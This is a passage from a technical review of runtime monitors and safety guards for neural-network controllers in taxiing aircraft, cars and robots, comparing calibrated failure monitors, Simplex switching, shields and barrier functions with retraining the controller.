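The second monitor also received information about skid marks, in windows of ten steps. It raised the alarm after ten steps on the marks. A stand-in for a human pilot then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet resumed control after the marks ended. The simulator provides exact information about skid marks, but a real aircraft would need a runway map or another sensor to provide it, since the camera is the component in doubt.

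Torfah and colleagues illustrate these results with example runs but give no rates of missed failures or false alarms. The monitors clearly found two real causes of failure, but it is unknown how reliably they would prevent the failures.

### Learning where a system may operate

A monitor of this kind defines an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to operate safely. Manufacturers usually write the domain as a description or checklist. In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022) instead learn it from simulations, as a program that can run on the vehicle.

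Their strictest definition includes a sequence of observations in the domain only if no run that produces those observations fails within the horizon. This would usually make the domain too small, because a single very rare failure in light rain would exclude light rain altogether. They therefore look for the monitor with the lowest cost:

cost = share of false alarms + w × share of missed failures.

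A missed failure counts w times as much as a false alarm. Suppose one monitor has 10% false alarms and 2% missed failures, and another has 4% of each. With w = 1, their weighted error totals are 12 and 8, so the second is better. With w = 5, the totals are 20 and 24, so the first is better.

Training alternates with search, as in the repair loops described earlier. After learning a monitor, the program tests it in new simulations, adds the missed failures and false alarms to the training data, and learns a new one. The test system was a simulated car that used a neural network to stay in its lane. Without a monitor, the lane-invasion rate was 21%.

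The initial monitors used only rain, cloud and the angle of the sun. The first reduced lane invasions but raised very many false alarms. The second raised fewer false alarms but missed more failures. Later rounds alternated between these two problems, and Torfah, Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that these signals could not support a better monitor. For example, the car still left its lane at junctions and sharp turns in good weather.

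Adding the road number and the car's location on that road to the monitors' inputs lowered both kinds of error, and the rates began to level off after the third round. Some of the new monitors raised the alarm shortly before a junction or sharp turn, but they still missed failures at driveways that resembled roads. A monitor that uses road numbers learns particular places on one map, so engineers would have to retrain it for another town.

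Torfah, Xie and colleagues used about 160 runs per test, too few to estimate each rate to within 7 percentage points with 95% confidence, as they intended. Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite, requires 377 independent runs for a two-sided margin of that size. With 163 runs, the margin is about 11 points, so some of the swings between rounds could be due to chance.

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a model of how the situation changes from one step to the next, then use it to calculate the risk. Suppose a vehicle waiting beside a runway drove onto it in 3 of 20 simulated cases. The model might record the probability as between 5% and 35% instead of exactly 15%, and the monitor would use the value in that range that gives the highest risk. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges,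 the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of the best possible monitor with the same observations. More simulations narrow the ranges and reduce unnecessary alarms. With the same amount of data, these monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained directly on the observations. However, engineers have to specify the possible states and the moves between them, which is difficult for a busy street.

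*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a car with several neural networks for lane keeping, each better in some conditions than in others. The monitor estimates the probability that each network will fail in the current conditions and selects the one least likely to fail. If none is safe enough, it switches to a fallback. In two simulated driving scenarios, this was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions. The monitor uses only the current conditions, so it would need recent history as an input to detect a long stretch of skid marks.

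### A monitor that uses the camera image

All the monitors so far depend on people choosing the right signals, and the first attempt on TaxiNet did not include skid marks. Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a monitor on the camera image, so that it could learn which features precede a failure.

The researchers drew random combinations of aircraft position, heading and conditions, rendered an image for each, and labeled the image a failure if the combination lay inside the neural reachable tube. The labels therefore describe what the whole system would do in the next 10 seconds, and nobody had to label images by hand. The 240,000 training images covered three runways, morning and night, and clear and overcast skies. The researchers used these images to train EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier already trained on other images. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics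 card.

The tests used only evening images, from the same three runways and from two new ones, at Newark and San Francisco. No evening images, and no images of the two new runways, had been used to build the monitor.

Many of the images it flagged showed the runway's edge or the kind of marking that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline. It also learned that some views that lead to failure by day are safe at night, when centreline lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. Previously, human analysts had to compare tubes and inspect images to find such patterns.

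The monitor made most of its mistakes near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. It also missed failures on a test runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

Using the image goes against the advice of Torfah and colleagues. It works here because the monitor is a separate network, trained for a different task, and can recognise misleading markings that TaxiNet cannot. But a dirty lens would affect both networks, and the monitor's training data does not prepare it for that.

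### Choosing the alarm threshold

The classifier gives each image a probability of failure, and engineers have to decide how high that probability must be to trigger the alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a specification alone cannot determine such thresholds, so they have to come from testing. Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from examples the classifier has not trained on.

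The ordinary version limits the error rate over all images, which is not enough for safety. If only 5% of images lead to failure, a monitor that never raises the alarm is right 95% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used the class-conditional version, which considers only the failures:

1. Collect n images that are known to lead to failure and were not used in training.
2. Give each image the score s = 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability of failure. A high score means that the classifier nearly missed the failure.
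3. Choose the share of failures that the monitor may miss, α. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and call the k-th one q.
5. In operation, raise the alarm whenever an image's score is q or less, which means whenever p is at least 1 − q.

Suppose engineers have 99 known failures and will accept missing 5%. Then k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the alarm goes off whenever the classifier's estimated probability of failure is 30% or more.

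This works because a new failure image, drawn in the same way as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking by score, assuming no ties. The monitor catches it if it takes one of the first 95 places, which has a probability of 95%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability. The same argument holds for any classifier, but a poor one needs a lower alarm threshold to catch the same share of failures, so it raises more false alarms.

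A stricter target requires more known failures. With 99 known failures and an allowed miss rate of 0.5%, k would be 100, but there are only 99 scores. The monitor could then guarantee that rate only by sounding the alarm on every image. Avoiding this requires at least 199 known failures.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 failures the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate is typically between about 90% and 98%. With thousands of failures, this variation becomes very small.

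### What calibration changed

Chakraborty and colleagues aimed to catch 99.5% of failures and calibrated the threshold on 40,000 images from the same conditions as the training data. This gave q = 0.981, so the alarm goes off when the classifier's predicted probability of failure reaches 1.9%. They compared this with the usual threshold of 50%. In the table, recall is the share of failure images that the monitor flagged, and accuracy is the share of all images that it classified correctly. The rows for single runways cover evenings with a clear sky.

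| Runway | Recall, usual threshold | Recall, calibrated | Accuracy, usual threshold | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Atlanta | 99.4% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| Eielson, Alaska | 98.1% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Newark (new) | 95.3% | 98.1% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.4% | 99.9% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Mean, clear and overcast | 98.0% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 89.8% |

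On average, calibration reduced the share of missed failures from 2.0% to 0.8%, but raised the share of misclassified images from 5.7% to 10.2%. At San Francisco, the calibrated monitor misclassified more than a quarter of the clear-sky images. It missed almost no failures, so nearly all of these errors were false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the fallback does. A false alarm does little harm if the aircraft briefly uses another sensor, but an aircraft that stops on the runway could block other traffic.

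These figures measure agreement with the reachable tube, which is a learned approximation. If the tube labels a state as safe when failure is unavoidable, the monitor can make the same mistake and the test will count it as correct.

A good monitor also depends on more than calibration. The earlier version by Gupta and colleagues, which had no calibration and used tubes computed on a grid, had recall of 90% to 97% on the same five runways.

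### Where the guarantee stops

The argument for the threshold requires new failure images to come from the same source as the calibration images. Images from an evening at Newark do not, and recall there was 98.1% under a clear sky, below the target of 99.5%. Recall also missed the target in four of the other nine combinations of runway and sky. Chakraborty and colleagues had said not to expect the guarantee to hold exactly in these tests. When they added images from the test conditions to the calibration set, mean recall rose to 99.5% and mean accuracy fell to 87.3%. Doing this for a new airport would require labeled failures from that airport, and therefore a new tube or many new simulations.

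Even on a familiar runway, the calibration images may not resemble those from normal operation. The researchers drew positions and headings at random from the whole range, but a taxiing aircraft spends most of its time near the centreline. Once a fallback intervenes, it also changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images the monitor receives.

The guarantee also covers all failures together, not each failure mode separately. With an allowed miss rate of 5%, a monitor could miss every failure caused by one marking if that marking accounted for less than 5% of the failure images.

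A rate per image also does not give a rate per run. An aircraft heading off the runway produces many images, so the monitor has several chances to raise the alarm. But these images look much alike, and a monitor that misses one may well keep missing them until it is too late to act. The calibration does not limit false alarms, and a long run offers many opportunities for them. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of safe images, independently of one another, a 30-second run at 25 images a second would have at least one false alarm more than 99.9% of the time. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer runs would have one.

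### Monitors trained without failures

Many monitors need no examples of failure. They detect signs that the network is uncertain or that its input is unusual, so they are attractive when failures are rare or no simulator is available. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the labels from their reachable tubes with three other ways of deciding which images to flag.

The **prediction error** method labels an image as a failure if TaxiNet's estimate is too far from the truth. It needs the true position during training but no failed runs. As described earlier, the states with large errors did not match those from which the aircraft left the runway. A monitor trained on these labels had the same mismatch.

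**Disagreement between networks.** The researchers trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting weights and flagged an image when the five estimates varied too much. This missed some failing states because all five versions confidently gave similar wrong answers. It also raised false alarms in some safe states near the middle of the tested range, where the versions disagreed.

SCOD, a curvature-based method, measures how a network's output would change if its weights changed slightly. It flags an image if this effect is very different from the effect for training images. Its flags matched the true failures more closely than those of the other two methods, but it was still wrong about many states on the left half of the map.

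All three methods also depended on a threshold, and changing it did not solve these problems. The comparison consists of maps of flagged states, with no recall or accuracy figures for the alternatives. It therefore shows the kinds of mistakes they make, but not how much worse they are overall.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) found that a monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety. It recommends judging monitors by how well they reject wrong predictions. This is a better test for a classifier on its own, but a wrong prediction is not the same as a vehicle failure.

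*MarMot* (2023) tested a monitor that checks whether a driving network's outputs stay consistent when its input image is altered. On a physical vehicle, it detected up to 65% of external problems, such as fog, and all internal ones, such as a network trained on wrongly labeled data. In simulation, it detected up to 54% of external problems and 88% of internal ones. The monitor did as well as or better than several other methods, including one based on disagreement between networks. These rates are not comparable with TaxiNet's because the vehicles, problems and definitions of success differed.

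RoboART, a method for robot arms by Majumdar and colleagues, also flags unusual images without failure data, but it is meant to predict success rates. Its threshold only makes the share of flagged images match the failure rate in ordinary conditions. The predicted rate can be right even if the flagged images come from runs that succeeded, so an accurate prediction for a whole condition does not show that the method could warn of a failure during a single grasp.

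Monitors for unusual inputs may still be useful alongside one trained on failures, because they are designed to detect unfamiliar features. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor handled yellow runway lines badly, and these lines were absent from its training data.

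## What happens after the monitor raises an alarm?

A guard can respond to an alarm by switching to another controller, blocking a command or changing a planned path. All of these need time and space to work.

### The last moment to act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. If the alarm comes half a second late, the car covers another 10 m before it brakes, so it needs 60 m. If an obstacle is 55 m ahead, the car stops 5 m short of it when the alarm is on time, but hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h) when the alarm is late.

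*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between states that break no rule yet and states that are safe. A car travelling at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. A state is safe only if the available fallback can prevent failure from that state. If avoiding a crash requires swerving but the guard can only brake, the state is unsafe with that guard.

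Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller here was a person, but this kind of guard works the same way with a neural network, because it needs only the aircraft's state and a manoeuvre that can still prevent the collision.

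### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a simpler, trusted one, usually called the baseline controller. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's next command could put the system in a state from which the baseline controller cannot recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the baseline controller does not have to do the same job. For a delivery drone, landing safely may be enough.

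Engineers can compute the recoverable states in advance, for example by reachability analysis, so that the decision module only has to check whether the next state is one of them. Alternatively, the module can simulate the fallback manoeuvre during operation and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill or in a clear holding circle. According to Hobbs and colleagues, simulation works better for complex systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

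*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16s steered by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

A late switch interferes less with the advanced controller. In tests on a simulated local power grid, the guard in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. This is efficient if the system model is accurate, but it leaves little time for a delay like the half second in the braking example.

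The guard also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the baseline controller stays in charge forever, so one brief alarm ends the use of the advanced controller. Switching back immediately can be just as bad. Suppose a guard brakes when the gap to the next car falls below 20 m and hands back control as soon as the gap exceeds 20 m. If the advanced controller targets a 15 m gap, it closes in again immediately, and the car alternates between braking and accelerating. Waiting until the gap reaches 40 m slows the alternation, but it continues until somebody corrects the advanced controller, for example by retraining it on the takeovers, as described earlier.

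### Blocking only the dangerous actions

A shield blocks only the actions that could lead to failure and lets the controller choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified, finite-state model of the environment. The program treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. It first marks the failure states. It then marks any state from which the environment can lead to a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. It can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

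In the earlier example, a car approaches an obstacle at 3 m/s and can slow down by 1 m/s each second. A shield would let the car keep its speed when it is 9 m away but make it brake at 6 m. The car is then 4 m away at 2 m/s, and the shield would let it keep that speed for another second. It would have to brake again at 2 m and at 1 m, where it stops.

The shield may permit a fatal action if the simplified model leaves out something the real surroundings can do, and it forbids harmless actions if the model includes too much.

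### The smallest safe correction

Steering and braking commands vary continuously, so a guard can adjust them slightly instead of blocking them. Control barrier functions are a common way to calculate the adjustment. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Control barrier functions correct commands during operation, unlike the barrier functions described earlier, which are used to prove that a finished controller is safe.

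The function h(x) is positive inside a safe set of states and zero at its edge. At every step, the guard solves this problem:

minimise |u − u_ref|² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x), with u within the vehicle's limits.

Here u_ref is the command the controller proposes, u is the command the vehicle receives, and f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes. The left side of the condition is therefore the rate at which h changes. The positive constant γ limits how fast h may fall. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at the edge of the safe set h may not fall at all. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that for many vehicles choosing u is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

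For the braking car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, v²/8. The condition then limits the acceleration to at most −4 + 4γh/v. Suppose the controller commands a constant 20 m/s. Each row of the table is a separate case in which the car is still travelling at that speed.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Command with γ = 0.5 | Command with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | no change | no change |
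| 70 m | 20 m | brake at 2 m/s² | no change |
| 60 m | 10 m | brake at 3 m/s² | no change |
| 55 m | 5 m | brake at 3.5 m/s² | brake at 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | brake at 4 m/s² | brake at 4 m/s² |

The smaller γ is, the earlier and more gently the guard brakes. Guards that use only the safe set typically act at its edge, which here means full braking at 50 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) converts such a set into a barrier function so that engineers can choose how early the guard acts.

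At 45 m, the condition requires more than 4 m/s² of braking, so the problem has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for finding such conflicts between safety and the vehicle's limits in advance, but only for systems with linear equations of motion.

A correction that keeps the vehicle safe can still stop it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would always bring the system to its goal without a guard. Adding a guard can make the system stop in the wrong place, circle forever or drift away without limit.

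### Correcting a plan that would break the law

Other guards correct the path a car plans for the next few seconds. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo. It calculates the robustness value of a traffic law for the planned path, using Apollo's own predictions about traffic lights and other road users. If the value is below a threshold, REDriver changes the path before Apollo turns it into commands.

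In one REDriver example, the car is 44 m from a stop line and plans to be 8 m from it after six seconds. After eight seconds, when the light turns red, it would be just past the line. The monitored value first falls below the threshold of 10 at six seconds, when it is 6.15. REDriver uses gradients to find which quantity under the car's control would raise the value most, which here is the distance to the stop line, with a gradient of 0.5. Dividing the shortfall of 3.85 by 0.5 gives 7.7, so REDriver moves the planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 m.

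Sun and colleagues tested three junctions where Apollo often broke the rules for traffic lights, with 100 runs per setting.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40% passed | 73% | 99% | 80% |
| Single-direction | 18% passed | 26% | 96% | 35% |
| T-junction | 45% passed | 41% | 42% | 43% |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver often acted too late. With a threshold of 1.0, it acted too often, because many acceptable plans have a value of exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans it changed from about 4% to 43%. At the T-junction, the best result with any threshold was 55%. Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop there, which overrides the planned path.

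The check itself never took more than 12 milliseconds. Apollo's usual mistake at the first two junctions was to stop at a green light when it had room to cross, so the high pass rates are not evidence of fewer crashes.

### Keeping an escape plan that works without the camera

REDriver assumes that the car's sensor data are correct, and the other guards described so far also require the vehicle's state. If the alarm means that the camera has become unreliable, the guard may lose this information just when it has to act. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem with model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

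At every step, their controller makes a normal plan and an escape plan. The escape plan uses only sensors the engineers trust, and must end in a recovery set, a group of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. For an aircraft on a runway, this could mean standing still. Both plans must begin with the same command, so the vehicle is still on its escape plan after carrying out that command. If an alarm comes at the next step, the vehicle follows the rest of the escape plan.

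The proof of safety requires the following:

- The trusted sensors stay accurate when the camera fails.
- Until the alarm, errors in the camera-based estimates stay within a stated bound.
- Disturbances such as wind also stay within known limits.
- Engineers know a recovery set and how to remain in it.
- An escape plan exists at the start.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road without risking a landing on it. The controller kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed down, and crossed only after it found an escape plan that ended on the far side. Another controller, which looked for an escape only after the camera failed, landed on the road. Both tests used a perfect monitor.

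The researchers then tested the method with an imperfect monitor on the runway taxiing task. They trained a network on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, to estimate the aircraft's position, and let the weather worsen during the test runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

They calibrated the monitor on the first moment in each run when the estimate was wrong by more than 1.3 m or 7 degrees. This gives a limit on missed faults per run, which Chakraborty and colleagues could not provide because they calibrated on separate images. If n calibration runs contain a fault and engineers choose a tolerance δ, the chance of missing a new fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1). With 99 such runs and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 6%. Like the earlier guarantee, this limit holds only if new runs have the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs.

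Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 new ones. The share of missed faults stayed within every limit they tried, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in an emergency stop would otherwise have ended off the runway. The other stops were unnecessary, and each one also ended the journey because the method has no way to resume normal taxiing after an alarm.

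### When acting on an alarm does harm

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when interventions are worthwhile. Let p be the share of runs that fail without a guard, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The guard changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, so it helps only if p > d/(r + d).

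The researchers tested this on language-model agents, which carry out tasks in a series of steps. A small monitoring model predicted failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it gave a failing case a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several pieces of information, undoing actions lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded.

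In simulated household tasks, another agent failed 89% of the time. A pilot with 50 tasks gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so interventions should help if the failure rate is above 82%. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The researchers estimate that even perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points on the questions, so a better monitor would not have made much difference there.

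Few guards would meet this condition for a vehicle that fails in 1% of runs, but the condition gives preventing a failure the same weight as spoiling a successful run. Suppose a guard prevents 90% of crashes and causes needless stops in 5% of the other runs. In 10,000 runs, it prevents 90 crashes and causes 495 needless stops, so it is worthwhile if a crash is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless stop.

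Measuring r and d requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) determined this for two vision-language-action models controlling a simulated robot arm. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the model at regular points in 1,562 runs, then restarted from those points 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot continued as it was, while in others it first followed a fixed recovery script that made it pause, put down anything it was holding and pull back its arm.

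In 14 of the 66 failures in one test set, continuing from at least one saved point had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. Allowing the recovery script as well raised this to 34. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220, while a monitor that watched for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. The script was not always better than continuing. For a version of the model that the researchers had weakened by adding noise, it reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

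The researchers also calculated the penalty for stopping the robot after an alarm and starting again, counting a reset as 1 and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. Stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of step 220 reduces the penalty by about 0.09. A false alarm adds about 1.24, which cancels the benefit of about 14 correct alarms. Since only 14% of runs failed, the monitor could interrupt about 1% of successful runs before false alarms outweighed the benefit, but it interrupted 7.25%. Even for a detector that flagged every failure at the very start, the limit would be 3.3%.

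Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons based on cost. On the weakened models, which failed more often, one type of monitor did reduce costs in three of six tests. All the failures in the study were timeouts, which waste only time. A guard that prevents collisions could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

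Retries can also make a monitor look better than it is, because a second attempt may succeed by chance. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends comparing interventions with the same number of attempts.

### Avoiding a crash but failing the mission

A car can obey every safety rule and still fail at its task, for example by missing a required stop or running out of fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a guard that checks for both kinds of failure. Before the car carries out a command, the guard predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or the road's edge, enter a forbidden area, or become unable to complete its route within its fuel budget. A fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

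They deliberately inserted faulty commands into simulated motorway drives, with 108 runs per method.

| Guard | Missions completed | Average number of fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 30.3 |
| Safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

The Simplex guard detected none of the mission faults because it had no information about the mission. The guard that checked only the current state is a more useful comparison because it had the mission rules. It detected 41% of the faults, but usually too late to save the mission. Looking one step ahead raised the completion rate to 52%, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%. Looking further ahead added almost nothing. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a learned driving policy completed 28% of its missions alone and 75% with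 the guard.

Looking ahead also caused some unnecessary interventions. On drives without inserted faults, the four-step version rejected 8% of the commands that would have been fine.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 missions that failed despite the guard. The fallback took over in all of them but could not save the mission, often because of dense traffic, and 24 also involved a failure of vehicle safety. The guard detected the fault late or not at all in only nine, so a more capable fallback would probably have saved more missions than a better monitor.

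## Is it better to repair the controller or to guard it?

Few experiments have tried both repair and guarding on the same system. Chakraborty and colleagues did so with TaxiNet. They used the failures in their neural reachable tubes to train a runtime monitor and to retrain the network.

In the guarded version, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s every time the monitor flags an image, and stops if the flags continue long enough. This cut the share of starting states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. Running the monitor also slowed the control loop from 33 to 25 cycles a second, so at 5 m/s the aircraft travels 20 cm between commands instead of 15.

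For the repair, the researchers added failure images from clear mornings and nights at Grant County to TaxiNet's original training set, repeating them so that the original images would not outweigh them. One round of retraining shrank the set of failing states by 20%. In 125 random runs at Atlanta, which supplied none of the new images, the network's prediction error fell by 10%. But the retrained version did worse than the original from some starting states at Atlanta, and it failed where another runway joins from the right, a view missing from the new images.

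### Can the two figures be compared?

The guard's 42% comes from a single test case. Chakraborty and colleagues do not name the runway, but Gupta and colleagues had reported the same 25.75% for an evening test at Grant County. The same fallback reduced the share only to 18.24% with their earlier monitor, which missed more failures. The 20% for retraining is an overall figure with no stated conditions. The accompanying maps show morning conditions, which the new training images covered.

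Both percentages also depend on how much ground beside the runway the calculation includes. Gupta and colleagues' grid at Grant County extended 11 m to each side of the centreline, so 9% of its states were off the runway from the start. If the 25.75% includes those states, the guard reduced the remaining failures from about 16.7% to 5.7%, or by two-thirds.

For their neural tubes, Chakraborty and colleagues sampled positions up to 15 m from the centreline, and a third of that range is off the runway. This makes a 20% reduction in failures much harder to achieve, because retraining can't save an aircraft that starts off the runway. If the failures on the runway are the same in both cases, a 20% reduction would require preventing about 75% of them, compared with 31% on the narrower grid. The published numbers therefore don't show which remedy prevented more failures.

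The two remedies can also save different states. Retraining changes only the network's estimates, so at best the controller will perform as well as it would with the aircraft's exact position. Chakraborty and Bansal showed that some states near the edge still fail even then. Slowing down can save some of these, because the simulated aircraft turns at the same rate at any speed, so a slower one moves less far sideways while it turns.

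However, slowing down can make the guard look better than it is. The tubes cover only the next 10 seconds. Even if the monitor flags all 25 images every second, the aircraft is still moving at 2.5 m/s after 10 seconds and needs another 12.5 m to stop. It could run off the runway in that distance and still count as safe. An aircraft that stops on the runway also counts as safe, although it has not finished taxiing.

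The other fallback switches to a noisy satellite position and lets the aircraft carry on. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it made the failing set much smaller but give no percentage. This fallback also had information that the retrained network lacked. If the satellite position is that reliable, the aircraft could use it all the time.

### Stopping safely or finishing the task

In a more recent paper, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and task completion. They gave a robot arm three tasks, such as opening a drawer, and inserted six faults. Some rotated the arm's movement commands by 90 degrees or more, and others pushed its hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

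Their monitor tracks a learned danger score that should not rise on average. When the score rises too persistently to be plausibly due to chance, the monitor raises an alarm, and the arm stops and locks its joints. The researchers also used the recorded runs to update the policy by correcting its commands. The table covers 180 runs with faults for each version.

| Version | Left the workspace | Completed the task |
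|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 46.1% | 6.7% |
| Original policy, stopped at the alarm | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Updated policy | 0.6% | 56.1% |

Stopping the arm prevented most of the unsafe runs but could not make it do its job. Updating the controller did both, but it had a considerable advantage because the researchers tested it on the same faults and starting positions as before. Once the data show that every command comes out rotated by 90 degrees, the correction is fairly simple. The guard had no such information, and it would have been the only protection on the day the fault first appeared. But in some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

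### When a repair pays for itself

A single repair solves a problem that a guard would have to handle every time it came up. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, measured this difference on small simulated systems whose controllers already had a safety certificate. They added obstacles that the certificate did not cover. Their repair draws a box around each new obstacle and adjusts the certificate inside the box, changing the controller there only if necessary. They compared this with a shield, which had to check every command.

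The table shows the total computing time over 200 runs. The last column divides the computing time for the repair by the shield's average computing time per run.

| System and number of new obstacles | Repair | Shield | Runs before the repair is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, one | 67.9 s | 269.8 s | about 50 |
| B1, three | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | about 33 |
| B2, one | 50.1 s | 102.0 s | about 98 |
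| B2, three | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | about 146 |

With three obstacles, the repaired systems succeeded in every run, while the shielded ones succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs. Repair is the better choice for a rockfall that will block a mine tunnel for months. For a parked lorry that will be gone after ten trips, the shield uses fewer resources on either system. Lv and colleagues also distinguish between lasting and temporary changes.

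Repairs can also take too long to be the only protection. On a simulated pendulum, the first repair took more than 15 minutes, although the next two took less than 90 seconds each. A vehicle that meets a new obstacle has to stop or rely on a guard until the repair is finished.

### What each remedy requires

| | Repair | Runtime guard |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Access to the weights or code, correct examples and often the old training data | A monitor, and a fallback that still works when the controller fails |
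| Unforeseen failures | Helps if they resemble known ones | Helps if the monitor notices them and the fallback can handle them |
| Running cost | Usually none | Computing time for every check, and an interruption for every false alarm |
| Side effects | New failures in situations that used to go well | Needless stops, repeated switching, getting stuck |
| Proof | Possible for small controllers and simple vehicle models | Possible for any controller, if the fallback, sensors and vehicle model meet the assumptions |
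| Updates | Retrain or edit, then test everything again | Adjust or retrain the monitor without touching the controller |

The choice often depends on how much access engineers have to the controller. A company that buys a driving system without access to its internals can't retrain it, but it can add a guard. Chakraborty and colleagues could retrain TaxiNet only because they had its weights, its training settings, its original images and a simulator that supplied correct labels. But their guard also needed many labelled failures, so adding a guard does not always spare engineers from collecting data.

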